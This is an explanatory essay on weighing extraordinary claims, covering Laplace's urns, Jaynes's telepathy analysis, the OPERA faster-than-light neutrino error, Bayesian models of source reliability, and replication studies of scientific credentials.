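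Laplace also answered some unnamed writers who thought that a witness to something extraordinary deserves as much belief as any other, because seeing it is no different from seeing something ordinary. They imagined one witness who saw a man dead two weeks ago and another who saw him alive yesterday. They argued that neither report is strange alone, so there is no reason to doubt the two together.

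Laplace replied with two more urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone takes a ball from one urn, drops it into the other, and then draws a ball from the second. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, watch one draw each, and both report a white ball. Taken alone, each report is 90% likely to be true. But for both to be true, a white ball must have gone in among a million black ones and been the next ball drawn. Given the two reports, the probability that both are true is 81/18,000,082, or about 1 in 222,000. It would have been 81% if the two draws had come from unconnected pairs of urns.

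The same reasoning applies to the energy device. One meter shows 100 watts going in and another shows 120 watts coming out. Nobody in an ordinary workshop would question either reading alone, but together they conflict with the conservation of energy. It is therefore very likely that at least one reading is wrong or that the inventor has missed an input.

### Are strange claims strong evidence?

Robin Hanson has used this kind of reasoning to defend people who make strange claims. Most people never say that their coffee has broken a law of mechanics. If hardly anyone would say so falsely, the claim is strong evidence that it happened. Hanson thinks the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is appropriate only when people tend to claim more than their evidence justifies.

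Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, replied in *some claims are just too extraordinary* that such claims are evidence but may not be enough. He wouldn't believe a person who said that their coffee was violating the conservation of angular momentum, but might believe the same report in *Physics Today* after at least three replications. Some invented numbers show how a person's claim can be excellent evidence and still not be enough. If one person in a million would say this falsely, the likelihood ratio can be as high as a million. Even then, if the intrinsic odds are 1 to $10^{15}$, the odds are still a billion to one against the claim. Yudkowsky considers a replicated report stronger because scientists designed the process to keep out false claims, and he thinks replication does more than peer review to keep them out.

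Hanson turned the dispute into mathematics in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. Someone warns of a coming disaster. Large disasters are rarer than small ones, and with $y$ for the logarithm of the size, the prior falls off as $e^{-vy}$, where $v$ is a constant. The claimant has a noisy signal $s$ of the true $y$. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate is

$$s - v\sigma^2$$

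The best estimate of a disaster's size is lower than the signal, because a large signal more often comes from a smaller disaster and upward noise than from a larger disaster and downward noise. The claimant gains from accuracy but also from attention, which grows with the size of the disaster announced, and chooses imperfectly what to announce. Hanson finds that listeners should make two subtractions from the natural logarithm of the forecast death toll, one for the exaggeration that attention rewards and one for the claimant's imperfect choices. Neither depends on the size of the forecast. If they add up to 2, listeners should lower a forecast of a million deaths to about 135,000, and a forecast of a thousand to about 135.

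In this model, listeners need no special skepticism for the most extreme claims. But that result depends on the prior that Hanson chose. Under a power law, each doubling in size makes a disaster rarer by the same factor, so no single step up is much harder to believe than the one before. Energy devices do have such a step, because going from 99% to 101% efficiency would contradict known physics. If an inventor reports 101%, by far the most likely explanation is an ordinary machine and a small error. Hanson grants that other models might give different results.

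Hanson's argument works well for a claim from an old friend who has never said anything odd before, but a physicist can get claims from anyone in the world. If one person in a million falsely announces an energy device in a given year, there will be about 8,000 false announcements. Some of them will reach the physicist whether or not energy is conserved, so receiving one more is almost no evidence that it isn't.

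### One report against a long record

Palonen, a physicist at the University of Helsinki, found a different reason to take strange reports seriously. Earlier calculations treated the record of past events as certain. If that record contains $n$ common events and no uncommon ones, a standard rule gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that the next event will be uncommon. But we usually know about the common events from other people's reports, which could also be wrong.

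Palonen's model has two unknowns. One is $v$, the probability that the uncommon event happens on any occasion, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The other is $d$, the probability that a report is wrong, which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. After $n$ reports of the common event, one witness reports the uncommon one. As $n$ grows, the probability that this witness is right approaches one half, whereas under the simple rule it would approach zero.

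The reason is that a long uniform record is evidence about the witnesses as well as about the world. If witnesses were often wrong, some of them would have reported the uncommon event by mistake. For large $n$, the probability of a perfectly uniform record is about

$$e^{-n(v+d)}$$

Since $v$ and $d$ appear in the record in the same way, it lowers both to about $1/n$. The new report is either a true report of an uncommon event, with a probability of about $v$, or a false report, with a probability of about $d$, and the record doesn't favor either possibility.

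This is a neat argument, but the prior on $v$ matters a great deal. Spreading belief evenly from 0 to 1 leaves no special weight for $v=0$, which is what an exact law of nature would mean. Palonen acknowledges that the model leaves out this kind of structure. Suppose we add it, with a probability $\pi$ that the event never happens and the rest spread as before. For large $n$, the odds that the witness is right become roughly

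$$\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi n}$$

If $\pi$ is one half, the probability is $1/(n+2)$, the same as under the simple rule. After a million uniform reports, a single contrary report would have about one chance in a million of being right. Palonen's one half is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that conservation of energy is exact.

The model also assumes that all the witnesses are alike. Palonen considers it biased to assume, without agreed grounds, that reports of uncommon events are less reliable, but sometimes there are grounds. Millions of people have noticed that their machines need fuel, and none of them had anything to gain by saying otherwise, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of an inventor who is looking for investors. If that inventor's false-report rate is 1% and $v$ is about one in a million, the odds that the claim is true are about 1 to 10,000.

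Palonen considers the case where some earlier reports of the uncommon event are known to be false. With three false reports and a long record of common events, the probability is still about 20%, which Palonen takes to show that a few false reports don't matter much. For a long enough record, the equations give a probability of $1/(k+2)$ after $k$ false reports. Fifty false reports would therefore lower it to about 2%, and inventors have built far more than fifty energy devices that didn't work.

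The model suits Palonen's own example better. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, and many scientists refused to believe it. The rule against such patterns came from the crystals people had examined until then and did not follow from any basic law of physics, so an exception was always a real possibility.

### Error, self-deception and fraud

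A person can make a false claim through an honest mistake, such as misreading a meter. They can also persuade themselves it's true, for example by finding a reason to drop each run that didn't work. Or they can lie. The false-report rate is the sum of the rates of these three causes, as long as we assign each false claim to only one of them.

The percentages for the energy device are invented to illustrate how the parts add up. Each is the probability that the builder of a device that doesn't work will announce, by that route, that it does.

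| Route to a false claim | Hobbyist | Physicist | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 30% | 1% | Different instruments and methods |
| Self-deception | 19% | 0.8% | Blind tests, with the analysis fixed in advance |
| Fraud | 1% | 0.2% | Tests by outsiders with their own equipment |
| Total | 50% | 2% | |

If a working device would certainly lead to an announcement, the likelihood ratio is 2 for the hobbyist and 50 for the physicist. The physicist's training mainly reduces the chance of honest error, because physicists know many of the ways a power measurement can go wrong. It reduces the chance of fraud much less, and an expert may be better at hiding fraud.

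Because the parts add, removing one may not help much. If a colleague checks the physicist's instruments so thoroughly that honest error becomes impossible, the total falls from 2% to 1%, and the ratio only doubles. Raising it further would require reducing the chance of self-deception or fraud.

Laplace separated mistakes from lies for the same reason. Suppose the witness to the white ball lies one time in ten and also, independently, sees the wrong color one time in ten. The report is wrong when exactly one of these happens, which is 18% of the time. When both happen, the witness tells the truth by accident. The probability that the ball was white falls from about 0.9% to about 0.45%.

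### Why more data may not help

The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed how these routes can affect a very large body of data. His example, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), comes from experiments that Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman described in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five kinds of card another person was looking at. By chance, she would have been right about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials (20%). She was right 9,410 times (25.4%).

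That rate is 25.8 standard deviations above chance. The data are about $10^{136}$ times as probable if Stewart really could guess at that rate as they are if she was only lucky. A believer in telepathy could start with almost any prior and still end up practically certain. Jaynes imagines how angry and dismayed such a believer would be that other people still didn't believe in telepathy.

The calculation goes wrong by comparing telepathy only with luck. Jaynes adds hypotheses under which the report is false for some other reason, and calls them all "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Someone may have kept poor records. Stewart may have amused herself with a small mirror that the experimenters didn't notice. The experimenters may have left out her bad days, or made up the whole thing. With $T$ for telepathy, $L$ for luck, $F_1, F_2, \dots$ for the various kinds of deception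 and $D$ for the reported data, the odds on telepathy are

$$\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{P(L)\,P(D\mid L) + \sum_i P(F_i)\,P(D\mid F_i)}$$

After 37,100 trials, the term for luck is so small that we can ignore it. If deception would produce the same scores as easily as telepathy would, the probabilities of the data cancel, and the odds can't rise above

$$\frac{P(T)}{\sum_i P(F_i)}$$

The odds on telepathy can be no higher than its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of deception. Jaynes puts the prior probability of telepathy at about 1 in $10^{10}$. If the various kinds of deception add up to 1 in 1,000, a figure I chose only for illustration, the odds on telepathy are at most 1 to 10 million.

 

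At Stewart's success rate, deception would overtake luck as the better explanation after about 800 trials. Telepathy would overtake luck after about 2,700, but by then deception would be far ahead of both. Neither the remaining 34,000 trials nor another million would narrow the gap between telepathy and deception. Jaynes points out that the more spectacular the scores are, the stronger the evidence that something was wrong with the experiment. He adds that later writers found further evidence of deception in Soal's work.

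The limit applies only to data that deception would explain equally well, so a different kind of test can overcome it. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for analyzing signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the real improvement was so large that they found it easier to believe the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing. More examples chosen by the inventors would have been much less convincing, because the doubters suspected the inventors.

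### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, a large team of physicists called OPERA reported that nearly massless particles called neutrinos seemed to have traveled faster than light. The neutrinos traveled about 730 kilometers from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had timed more than 15,000 of them over three years. The measured speed differed from the speed of light by about 6 standard deviations, so chance was a very poor explanation.

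The team's credentials were excellent, and fraud was never a serious possibility. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake, and they asked others to help find one instead of announcing that Einstein was wrong. They claimed only that they had an early arrival time they couldn't explain, which was true. The extraordinary claim, that the neutrinos had gone faster than light, went a step further.

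That step was intrinsically unlikely. It conflicted with special relativity and with observations of a 1987 supernova, whose neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light after traveling for about 168,000 years. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's appeared to, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The supernova's neutrinos had much lower energies, so the comparison wasn't conclusive, but it made the effect less likely.

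In November 2011, the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which made it clearer when each neutrino had set out. Twenty more neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake in matching the arrivals to the long pulses of the original experiment, but not an error in the clocks, because the new measurement used the same timing system. A few months later, the team found a badly connected optical fiber that had delayed a timing signal, along with a smaller fault in a clock. Measurements from ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, showed no sign that neutrinos from the same beam were faster than light.

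Suppose that a team this careful would miss an error of this kind in one out of 100 such measurements, and a less careful team in one out of five. The likelihood ratios could then be at most 100 and 5. With intrinsic odds of 1 to 1,000,000, the starting odds would be at most 1 to 10,000 for OPERA and 1 to 200,000 for the other team. OPERA's expertise would make the claim twenty times as credible, but a loose cable would still be far more likely than faster-than-light neutrinos.

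## How an implausible claim changes trust in the claimant

When a physicist with two hundred papers announces a device that produces more energy than it uses, colleagues may take the device slightly more seriously and the physicist much less seriously. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the announcement is evidence about the physicist as well as the device. If energy is conserved, the device can't work, so anyone who says it does is mistaken or dishonest.

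Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who is fairly sure that vaccines don't cause autism and then sees a distant acquaintance say on social media that they do. If Anna had considered the acquaintance very reliable, she should now find the claim somewhat more likely and the acquaintance somewhat less reliable. The size of each change depends on what we assume about unreliable people.

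### A reliable source or a coin toss

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proposed a simple model for scientific instruments that also works for people. A source is either reliable or a *randomizer*. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. A randomizer asserts the claim with probability $a$, whether or not the claim is true. The listener doesn't know which kind the source is, and gives it a probability $r$ of being reliable.

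Merdes and colleagues assume that an unreliable source answers as if by tossing a coin. Nobody answers scientific questions this way, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption as a minimal description for a listener who has no idea how such a source arrives at its statements.

If the claim is true, the source will assert it either by being reliable, with probability $r$, or by being a randomizer that happens to assert it, with probability $(1-r)a$. If the claim is false, only a randomizer will assert it. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

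$$\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

and the denominator is the false-report rate.

The same report also changes the probability that the source is reliable. With $h$ for the intrinsic plausibility of the claim, a reliable source asserts it with probability $h$, because that is the probability that it is true. A randomizer asserts it with probability $a$. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability that the source is reliable is

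$$\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose the energy device has an intrinsic plausibility of one in a million, the physicist is 90% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable physicist would assert the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19. The announcement raises the probability that the device works to about 19 in a million, and lowers the probability that the physicist is reliable from 90% to about 18 in a million.

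The two results are close because most of the probability that the device works, 1.8 of the 1.9, comes from the case where the physicist is reliable. The other 0.1 comes from the case where the physicist is a randomizer who happened to be right. In this model, a reliable physicist's announcement is always true, so a listener can't reject the claim and keep full confidence in the physicist.

In odds form, the second formula multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by $h/a$, so trust falls if the claim is less plausible than $a$ and rises if it is more plausible. For the energy device, this divides the 9 to 1 odds that the physicist is reliable by 500,000.

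This lower figure shouldn't go back into the first formula, because that would count the implausibility of the device twice. The ratio of 19 already allows for the chance that the physicist is unreliable. Someone who recalculated it with the new, much lower reliability would get a ratio of almost exactly 1 and conclude that the announcement was no evidence.

In an earlier paper, *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann explain that the less plausible new information is, the more reliable its source must be before we should accept it. The formula quantifies this trade-off. With $a$ at one half, the energy device reaches even odds only if the chance that the physicist is unreliable is no more than 1 in 500,000. A publication record seems unlikely to justify that much confidence in anyone.

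### How easily a mistake leads to this claim

In science, $a$ represents how likely a mistaken researcher is to make this particular claim. If $a$ is 0.001 instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the likelihood ratio rises from 19 to about 9,000. The probability that the device works rises to about 0.9%, as does the probability that the physicist is reliable. Laplace's urns differ in the same way, because a mistaken witness is much less likely to report number 79 than to report the white ball.

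For an energy device, $a$ is probably large. A faulty power measurement gives a result that is too high or too low, so about half of these faults will produce an apparent surplus. An inventor who keeps adjusting the machine until a surplus appears will find one even more often. A value like 0.001 would suit a claim that errors rarely produce, such as ten exact wavelengths that match a theory the researcher had never heard of.

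Motives also affect $a$. In *Ramanujan*, the mathematician Hardy (1940) imagines an archbishop who professes faith in God to one listener and denies it to another. The denial is probably sincere, because an archbishop has many reasons to profess faith he lacks. Likewise, a physicist who reports a result that refutes their own theory has a lower $a$ than one who reports a result that confirms it.

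Drug companies often pay for studies of their own drugs. Osimani and Landes compare several ways to model a biased source in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In the philosopher François Claveau's model, an unreliable source always reports success, so $a$ is 1. The likelihood ratio is then $1/(1-r)$, which is only 10 for a source that is 90% likely to be reliable. Osimani and Landes prefer a model in which a biased study sometimes reports failure and an unbiased one sometimes makes random errors.

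Their second change matters for extraordinary claims, because the assumption that reliable sources never make mistakes is much too strong. The OPERA team truthfully reported what its timing system showed, but a loose fiber had produced the reading. The fuller version of the Bovens and Hartmann model can represent this. There the source reports a consequence of the claim, such as a surplus on a power meter, and the consequence has some probability $q$ of occurring even if the claim is false. If a true claim always produces the consequence, the likelihood ratio becomes

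$$\frac{r+(1-r)a}{qr+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose $q$ is 1%, because one careful test in a hundred has a hidden fault that looks like surplus energy. With $a$ at 0.5, the ratio falls only from 19 to 16. But the probability that the physicist is reliable falls to about 15% instead of 2 in 100,000, because a reliable physicist could have run one of the faulty tests. This seems a much fairer judgment of someone with a long record of good work. With $a$ at 0.001, the ratio falls from about 9,000 to 99. An unusual claim from an excellent source is therefore strong evidence only if honest errors also rarely lead to it.

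### Sources that are worse than random

The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model in which reliability is a matter of degree. The listener considers every value of $x$ from 0 to 1, where $x$ is the probability that what the source says is true. A source with $x=1$ is always right, one with $x=0.5$ is no better than a coin, and one with $x=0$ is always wrong. If the listener's average estimate of $x$ is $M$, a report changes the odds on the claim by

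$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{M}{1-M}$$

An average below one half makes this ratio less than 1, so the source's word counts against the claim. Merdes and colleagues give the example of an instrument whose scale is reversed, so it reads "hot" when it is cold. It is still useful to anyone who knows about the mistake.

After the report, the listener multiplies the weight on each value of $x$ by $xh+(1-x)(1-h)$, the probability that a source of that quality would have made the report, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a very implausible claim this probability is close to $1-x$, so weight moves toward lower values of $x$. If the listener starts with weights proportional to $x$, the average is two thirds. A stranger then makes three unrelated claims, each as implausible as the energy device. The first report doubles the odds that its claim is true and lowers the average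 to one half. The second leaves the odds of its claim unchanged, because a source with an average of one half is no more informative than a coin toss, and lowers the average to two fifths. The third report lowers the odds that its claim is true.

A source that starts with more trust loses less of it. If the listener's weights are proportional to $x^8$, the average is 90%, and one very implausible claim lowers it only to about 82%. The simple Bovens and Hartmann model gave 2 in 100,000 for the same physicist. The results differ because a source in Olsson's model can be right nine times in ten and still be wrong this time.

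Olsson's model is therefore better at representing fallible experts, but it has no equivalent of $a$. A false report always has probability $1-x$, however many other false reports the source could have made, so the model can't distinguish Laplace's number 79 from the white ball. Sources that are worse than random are also probably rare in science. A researcher who was wrong more often than a coin toss would need a systematic connection with the truth, such as a reversed sign in a calculation or a plan to deceive. Most bad research has no such connection, and a crank's support for a theory is usually no evidence against it.

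### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations. In each run, a simulated listener heard ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. After each report, the listener revised its confidence in the hypothesis and its trust in the source. The source's true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a thousand runs for each combination of reliability and base rate. The listeners started with a trust of about two thirds. For comparison, another listener kept its trust at 0.66 throughout, and an ideal one knew the source's true reliability from the start.

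When the listeners began with even odds on the hypothesis, revising their trust hardly helped. The two models were almost equally accurate, and only slightly more accurate than the listener whose trust never changed. None of them could recognize a consistent liar. A source that always lies gives ten matching reports, just like one that always tells the truth, and a listener who starts out mildly trusting will take the agreement as a sign of honesty.

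The researchers then gave the listeners the true base rate of the hypothesis. This helped the Olsson listener estimate the source's reliability, especially when the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false, but it improved the listener's beliefs about the hypothesis much less. When the base rate was extreme and the source was very good, the Olsson listener did worse than the listener with fixed trust because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports.

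If a scientist has made a real but unexpected discovery, a listener who lowers their trust after each report will give each new report less weight, even as the evidence accumulates. Merdes and colleagues trace part of the problem to updating one report at a time. This method treats the claim's truth and the source's reliability as unrelated after each report, although the report has just connected them. The final result can then depend on the order in which the reports arrive, which is hard to defend as rational.

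Analyzing all the reports together removes the effect of order, but the listener's initial trust affects how they interpret every report, and its influence doesn't fade as reports accumulate. Another difficulty is that in the Bovens and Hartmann model, a source that says yes, then no, then yes about the same hypothesis can't be reliable, so the listener has to disregard everything it said.

Neither model gives a way to set the initial level of trust. Merdes and colleagues conclude that without a record of how often a source has been right, a listener can't work out its reliability just by comparing its reports with uncertain beliefs. The 90% figure for the physicist therefore has to come from other evidence, such as results that other people have checked.

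### What people do

People seem to judge sources by what they say. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed this in online experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In one scenario, Michael is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. He says that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is either plenty to drink or Valium.

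In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing six such claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then learned who had made them and rated them again. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.8 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people from a different pool, the changes were +2.2 and −1.7.

Two other experiments measured how a claim changes trust in its source. Participants rated each source's reliability before and after reading its claim. In the first experiment, with 131 people, an expected claim raised the source's rating by about 0.5 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1. The second repeated the test with 79 other people. Expected claims again raised the rating by about 0.5, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, too small a change to tell whether there was any effect.

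The last experiment, with 416 people, didn't mention reliability. Participants read that Michael had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and then rated a new, neutral one, that a medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Neutral claims were rated about 0.6 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. The participants had apparently changed their opinion of the source without being prompted.

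Collins and colleagues take the lower ratings after unreliable sources as support for Olsson's model, since a source that answers at random should have no effect. But the participants first rated each claim without knowing its source, and may have assumed that it came from someone ordinary. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove some of the support this assumption gave the claim, lowering the rating even if they considered addicts no better than random. The unexpected claims were also fairly mild. Their initial ratings averaged 3.0 and 4.3 out of 10 in the two experiments that measured them, far higher than would be suitable for a claim about an energy device.

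Collins and colleagues warn that this habit could polarize groups. Suppose one reader gives a claim a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, and both are 90% sure that a scientist is reliable. The scientist then asserts the claim. With $a$ at one half, the first reader's trust rises to 94% and the second's falls to 64%. Both readers learned the same thing, but they will now disagree about the scientist's next claim too. This is another reason to base intrinsic plausibility on shared background knowledge, as Pigliucci and Boudry recommend.

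### When other sources agree

Trust that falls after a strange claim can recover if others make the same claim. The table continues the energy device example, with $h$ at one in a million, $r$ at 90% and $a$ at 0.5 for every source. It assumes that the sources are completely independent.

| Sources that agree | Probability that the device works | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
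| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.0019% | 0.0018% |
| 2 | 0.036% | 0.034% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 0.65% |
| 4 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% |
| 6 | 98% | 93% |

The first physicist ends up more trusted than at the start, without saying anything more. But these figures depend heavily on the six sources being independent. If the chance that all six share a fault producing a false surplus is even one in a thousand, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, and the probability that the device works can't exceed 0.1%.

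Bovens and Hartmann found that two positive reports from the same instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than two from different instruments. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is 80% probable after two reports from the same instrument and 77% probable after reports from two different ones. This happens when the instrument is initially doubtful but would rarely give a positive reading at random, so a second positive reading makes it look much more reliable. The result assumes that an instrument giving random readings produces each one independently. A badly calibrated meter gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the measurement adds much less support for the energy device.

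A second report of success can even make a claim less likely than it was after the first. Suppose a hypothesis has even odds, and its supporter is equally likely to be reliable or to report success whatever happens. Each of two different tests would succeed 30% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A report that the first test succeeded raises the probability of the hypothesis to 55%. A report that the second succeeded lowers it to 52%, because two reported successes in such difficult tests suggest that this person always reports success.

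Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people's trust falls and recovers in this way. In each of two experiments, 100 people thought a British stock market crash within six months was about 30% likely. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain the market would crash.

After an economist forecast a crash, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. In the first experiment, their ratings were about 11,000 times as probable if trust had changed as if it hadn't. Trust in the first economist rose again as a second and third agreed. When biologists forecast something participants already expected, a growing salmon population in Norway, trust in them rose slightly.

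The researchers then revealed that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same theories. Participants' belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell further if the school had a bad reputation. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the school's reputation, but their belief and trust still fell. Learning that the economists had gone to different schools had no such effect.

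*Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with 100 other people. Their average belief in the crash rose from 29% to 65% after three forecasts. It fell to 55% if the economists shared a good school and to 32%, almost its starting level, if they shared a bad one.

These results match the Bovens and Hartmann model in the direction of the changes, but not in their size. Participants initially rated economists as 64% reliable. Three independent sources of that quality should raise a probability of 29% to at least 90%, whatever $a$ is, but participants raised it only to 65%. They may have been too cautious, or may have suspected from the start that economists rely on much the same data. The researchers didn't ask participants for a value of $a$ and used only two scenarios, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation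 is right.

### Hardy and Ramanujan's letter

A claim's content can also raise trust in someone with no credentials. In January 1913, Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge, received nine pages of formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Port Trust of Madras who earned about £30 a year and had failed his college examinations. He stated theorems without proving them, and Hardy at first suspected a fraud, according to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics.

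Hardy later recalled that he recognized a few of the letter's formulas, including one by Laplace, and proved two of the integrals himself, with more trouble than he had expected. Some formulas for continued fractions (fractions nested endlessly inside one another) defeated him completely. He decided that these must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether the writer might be dishonest, but thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds with that much skill. According to IMSc, a mathematical institute in Chennai, Hardy went through the letter with his colleague John Littlewood after dinner, and by midnight they had concluded that its author was a genius.

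Hardy could check some of Ramanujan's formulas, which gave him a small record of success that the simulated listeners lacked. Suppose he began with a 1% chance that Ramanujan was a first-rate mathematician, and thought that anyone else would get a formula this difficult right one time in a hundred. The two integrals Hardy proved would change the odds from 99 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favor. That could justify considerable confidence in the formulas he couldn't prove. Recognizing Laplace's formula was weaker evidence, since Ramanujan could have copied it from a book.

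Hardy's remark about imagination concerns $a$. An unreliable author had almost no chance of producing those continued fractions, whereas anyone can write that a machine creates energy. Ramanujan's theorems were strange, but they were not extraordinary claims, because none required established mathematics to be wrong. An inventor could follow the letter's example and include results that physicists can check, but a few correct results would not outweigh the evidence for the conservation of energy.

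Of the fifteen Ramanujan theorems that Hardy quoted in his lecture, one was false and another was misleading. In the simple Bovens and Hartmann model, a single false theorem would have shown that Ramanujan was a randomizer. Hardy considered both mistakes further evidence of Ramanujan's ability, and the false theorem led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Still, in his reply of 8 February, Hardy told Ramanujan that it was essential to see proofs of some of the results.

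## What reputation and publication record predict

The physicist with the energy device had two hundred papers, and the earlier calculations used a 90% chance that such a person was reliable. Researchers have tested assumptions like this by comparing scientists' credentials with what later happened to their findings. Most of these studies use *replication*, in which other scientists repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. Some use retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper, usually because of errors or misconduct.

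Replication and retraction are both imperfect measures of whether a finding is correct. A mistaken finding will replicate if the second team repeats the mistake, as happened when OPERA timed its neutrinos again with the same faulty equipment. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, puts retractions at about 0.05% of the literature, far less than the share of findings that fail to replicate.

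The newest large set of replications comes from SCORE, a program on the credibility of the social and behavioral sciences. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new data gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

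A reader who knows only that a social scientist has published a positive result should give it roughly even odds of replicating. The scientist's credentials are useful to the extent that they change those odds.

### Number of papers

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the *equal-odds rule*, which holds that a person's successful works are, on average, a fixed share of all their works. If $N$ is the number of works and $\rho$ is the share that succeed, the expected number of successes is $\rho N$.

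Suppose that 5% of any physicist's papers become important. A physicist with 20 papers has a 64% chance of having written at least one important paper ($1-0.95^{20}$), and a physicist with 200 papers is almost certain to have done so. But either physicist's next paper has the same 5% chance of becoming important. People remember scientists for their best work, so a physicist can build a reputation by writing many papers without getting any better at it.

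In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large set of citation data, where a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any one of their papers, from first to last. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) calls this the random-impact rule and confirms it in further data. If the rule holds, the chance that a physicist's 201st paper is their most cited so far is 1 in 201.

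Sinatra and colleagues also found that some scientists consistently write papers with a high impact, which wouldn't happen if every paper were a ticket in the same lottery. They therefore described the impact of scientist $i$'s paper $\alpha$ as a product:

$$S_{i,\alpha} = Q_i\, p_{i,\alpha}$$

Here $Q_i$ stays the same throughout the scientist's career, and $p_{i,\alpha}$ is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating $Q$ from citation counts $c$:

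$$Q_i = e^{\langle \log c_{i\alpha}\rangle - \mu_p}$$

The first term in the exponent is the average logarithm of the citations to the scientist's papers, and $\mu_p$ is the average logarithm of the luck factor. Because the formula uses an average, writing more papers of the same standard doesn't raise $Q$ but lets us estimate it more precisely. The *h-index*, a popular measure of scientific standing, depends on both $Q$ and the number of papers, since a scientist has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each.

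*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation for $Q$ other than talent. Researchers who followed misprints from one reference list to the next had concluded that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. If so, a paper can become famous partly because it is already in many reference lists. An extended model of this copying could also produce scientists who seem consistently successful. Even if $Q$ measures ability, it describes a whole career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that $Q$ can't account for how a person's impact changes over time, so a thirty-year average may be a poor guide to this year's work.

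These results all concern the attention papers get, which may have little to do with whether they are correct. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) looked at correctness more directly in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*. They trained a machine-learning model on studies that people had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely 14,126 other papers were to replicate, nearly everything six leading psychology journals had published in twenty years. Papers by authors with more publications and a higher citation impact got higher estimates.

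This is the best evidence that a long list of papers means something, but it relies on the model's estimates. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found 37 duplicates among the model's 388 training examples. With the duplicates removed, the model was right 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the original. The bigger problem is that the model's estimates also rose with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns. If experienced authors write in a style that raises the estimates, they will score better even if their findings replicate no more often than other people's. SCORE gives another reason for caution, because none of the three automated methods it tested could consistently predict which findings would replicate.

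### Citations

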